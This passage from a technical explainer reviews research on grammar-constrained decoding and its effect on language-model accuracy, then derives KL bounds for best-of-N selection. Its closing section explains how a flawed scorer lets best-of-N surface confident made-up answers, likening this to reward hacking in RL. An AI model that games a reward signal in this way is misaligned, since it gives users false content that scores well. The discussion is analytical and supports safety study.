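*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) gives a theoretical reason why a strict format can do harm. If a grammar allows only "yes" or "no", the model must answer in a single step, without written working. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited kind of computation in one step. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that isn't enough to decide in general whether a path connects two points in a network. A grammar that allows working before the answer removes this limit. The proof of the limit covers only grammars with a finite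 set of outputs, so it doesn't apply to a JSON schema with an open-ended reasoning field.

CRANE lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only between two markers, such as << and >>. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on word problems whose answers are formulas. Qwen2.5-Math 7B got 38% right with CRANE, compared with 29% both when the grammar was applied throughout and when the model reasoned freely without one. CRANE produced valid formulas 94% of the time, compared with 82% for free reasoning without a grammar. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer.

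### What measurements from 2026 show

More recent studies partly support both sides. Asking a model for a format often lowers its accuracy, and enforcing the format usually lowers it only slightly further, with some large exceptions.

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of requesting a format from the effect of enforcing it by masking, in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Average accuracy across mathematics, science and logic problems was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when masking also enforced it. The request therefore accounted for 4.2 of the 5.8 points lost. Masking raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%.

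Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost little or nothing when they were only asked to use the format. But when masking forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found another exception when testing three models on 200 GSM8K problems, with their thinking mode off.

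| Accuracy | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

The request lowered Llama's score by 3.4 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 25.3. For Qwen3 8B, enforcement lowered the score by only 1.2 points, so Verma advises developers to measure the loss on their own model before enforcing a schema.

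In a larger comparison, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, used eleven open models and kept the prompt and expected format the same. Masking consistently matched or improved accuracy. They also prove that if the reasoning text stays fixed and the correct answer $y^*$ is valid, masking can't make that answer less likely:

$$p_{\text{mask}}(y^*) = \frac{p(y^*)}{\prod_t Z_t} \geq p(y^*).$$

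This is compatible with the distortion that Park and colleagues found. If B is the correct answer in the earlier example, masking leaves its probability at 10%, because all the probability recovered from invalid outputs goes to A. A corrected method would raise B to 92%. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the format changes the model's reasoning, as it did for GPT-5.4 nano.

Most of the gains in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments came from masks that ruled out impossible answers, such as a three-letter answer to a puzzle about four names. These masks raised accuracy by up to 17.4%, while masks that enforced only the format made less difference.

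How much a format hurts performance also depends on how much the model has to fill in. Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, asked models to solve hard mathematics problems while filling in a long JSON template. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was unaffected, but Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku scored 80.7% when asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the fall. Many of Haiku's answers reached the length limit before they were complete, which may be why Lee and colleagues saw no such loss in the same model. GPT-4o mini's score fell by 28 points even when it had enough space.

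Fan's explanation is that formatting competes with reasoning when a model has little spare capacity. But Sonnet and Haiku had nearly the same accuracy without JSON, so a developer couldn't have predicted from those scores which one would perform worse with it.

### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Letting the model reason before it formats recovers most of the loss. In Fan's test, Haiku scored 82.0% when it solved the problem in prose and then converted the solution to JSON. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then reformat the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy over writing directly in the format in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly lowered it in two. A second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids the second call by turning on masking when the model produces a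 trigger token after its reasoning, which adds only 10 to 20 tokens.

Masking takes little computation on current software. Verma found that a JSON constraint made generation 1.05 to 1.27 times slower. But a valid output can still be wrong. When Qwen3 8B had to follow a schema for calls to software tools, the share of valid calls rose from 84.5% to 100%, while the share with the right function and arguments rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

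### Choosing the best of several answers

Many requirements, such as a helpful explanation or a particular tone, can't be written as a grammar. Best-of-N selection can handle these because a reward model, as well as a checking program, can score the $N$ complete answers. This method reduced steering errors in the rewriting tests described earlier.

Selecting the highest-scoring of $N$ samples leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't cause forgetting, but it changes which answers users see. Suppose all possible answers to a prompt have different scores, and let $u$ be the probability that a random answer scores lower than a given one. Once sampled, that answer is selected if the other $N-1$ samples all score lower, which has probability $u^{N-1}$. Any of the $N$ samples could be that answer, so selection multiplies its probability by about $N u^{N-1}$. With 16 samples, an answer near the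 very top becomes almost 16 times as likely, while one in the middle is almost never selected.

Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives the KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the result is an upper limit for any prompt:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_0) \leq \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

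For $N = 16$, the limit is 1.84. The actual divergence can be smaller when the model has few distinct answers. If a model gives a good answer half the time and a bad one otherwise, choosing the better of two samples raises the good answer to 75%. The divergence is then 0.13, below the limit of 0.19.

The divergence from old to new has a much higher limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives it as $N - 1 - \ln N$, or 12.2 for 16 samples. The limit is higher because selection makes low-scoring answers extremely rare. The outputs can therefore lose the model's original variety even when the divergence from new to old is small.

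The main drawback is the computation required. Sampling sixteen 300-token answers means generating 4,800 tokens and scoring every answer, although enough hardware can do this in parallel. Each doubling of $N$ doubles the computation but raises the limit on divergence by less than 0.7. Selecting after each block of text, rather than after complete answers, generally achieves a similar trade-off between reward and divergence with about a tenth as many samples.

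Selecting a valid output from several samples can also replace masking. In the A and B example, at least one of 16 samples is valid 84% of the time. When there is a valid sample, returning the first one gives B about 92% of the time, which matches B's share of the model's valid outputs.

### When the scorer is wrong

Best-of-N returns the answer the scorer rates highest, even when that rating is wrong. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain a confident made-up claim, and the scorer rates these answers above every honest one. With a single sample, the user sees such an answer 1% of the time. With 16 samples, the user sees one whenever at least one of the 16 contains such a claim, which has a probability of $1 - 0.99^{16}$, or about 15%. With 256 samples, the probability is 92%. The score keeps rising with $N$ while the answers get worse, which is the same reward hacking that occurs in RL.

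Selection does limit how quickly this happens, because it can't make any kind of answer more than $N$ times as likely. A program that checks only a word limit would accept the nearly empty answers that training on constraints produced, but selection would return them often only if the original model already wrote them fairly often. RL has no such fixed limit, because each round of training can make the flawed answers more common in the next round.
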